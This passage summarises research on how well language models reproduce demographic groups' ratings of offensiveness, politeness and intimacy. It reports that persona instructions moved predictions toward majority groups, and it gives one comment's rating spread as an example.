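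Demographic details can also make predictions worse for the minority groups they are meant to help. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 language models to rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of a demographic group. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the real spread in each group. Without the instruction, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The instruction moved predictions closer to the real ratings of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

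*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reaches a more reassuring conclusion from four other rating tasks. The level of disagreement among annotators about a text predicted a model's agreement with them better than their demographic group did. The two findings are compatible, since a model's agreement with annotators can differ between groups but differ more between easy and contentious texts. The more reassuring study also measured agreement with individual annotators, whereas Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions within groups.

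One comment in their data illustrates why knowing a person's group helps so little in predicting their ratings. Four men and four women rated how offensive the comment was, and both groups had the same average. All four men chose one of two neighbouring points near the middle of the scale. Two of the women found it not offensive at all, one chose the midpoint and one found it very offensive. When told to answer as a woman, Llama 70B gave an 84% probability to "not offensive at all", but only two of the four women chose that rating.
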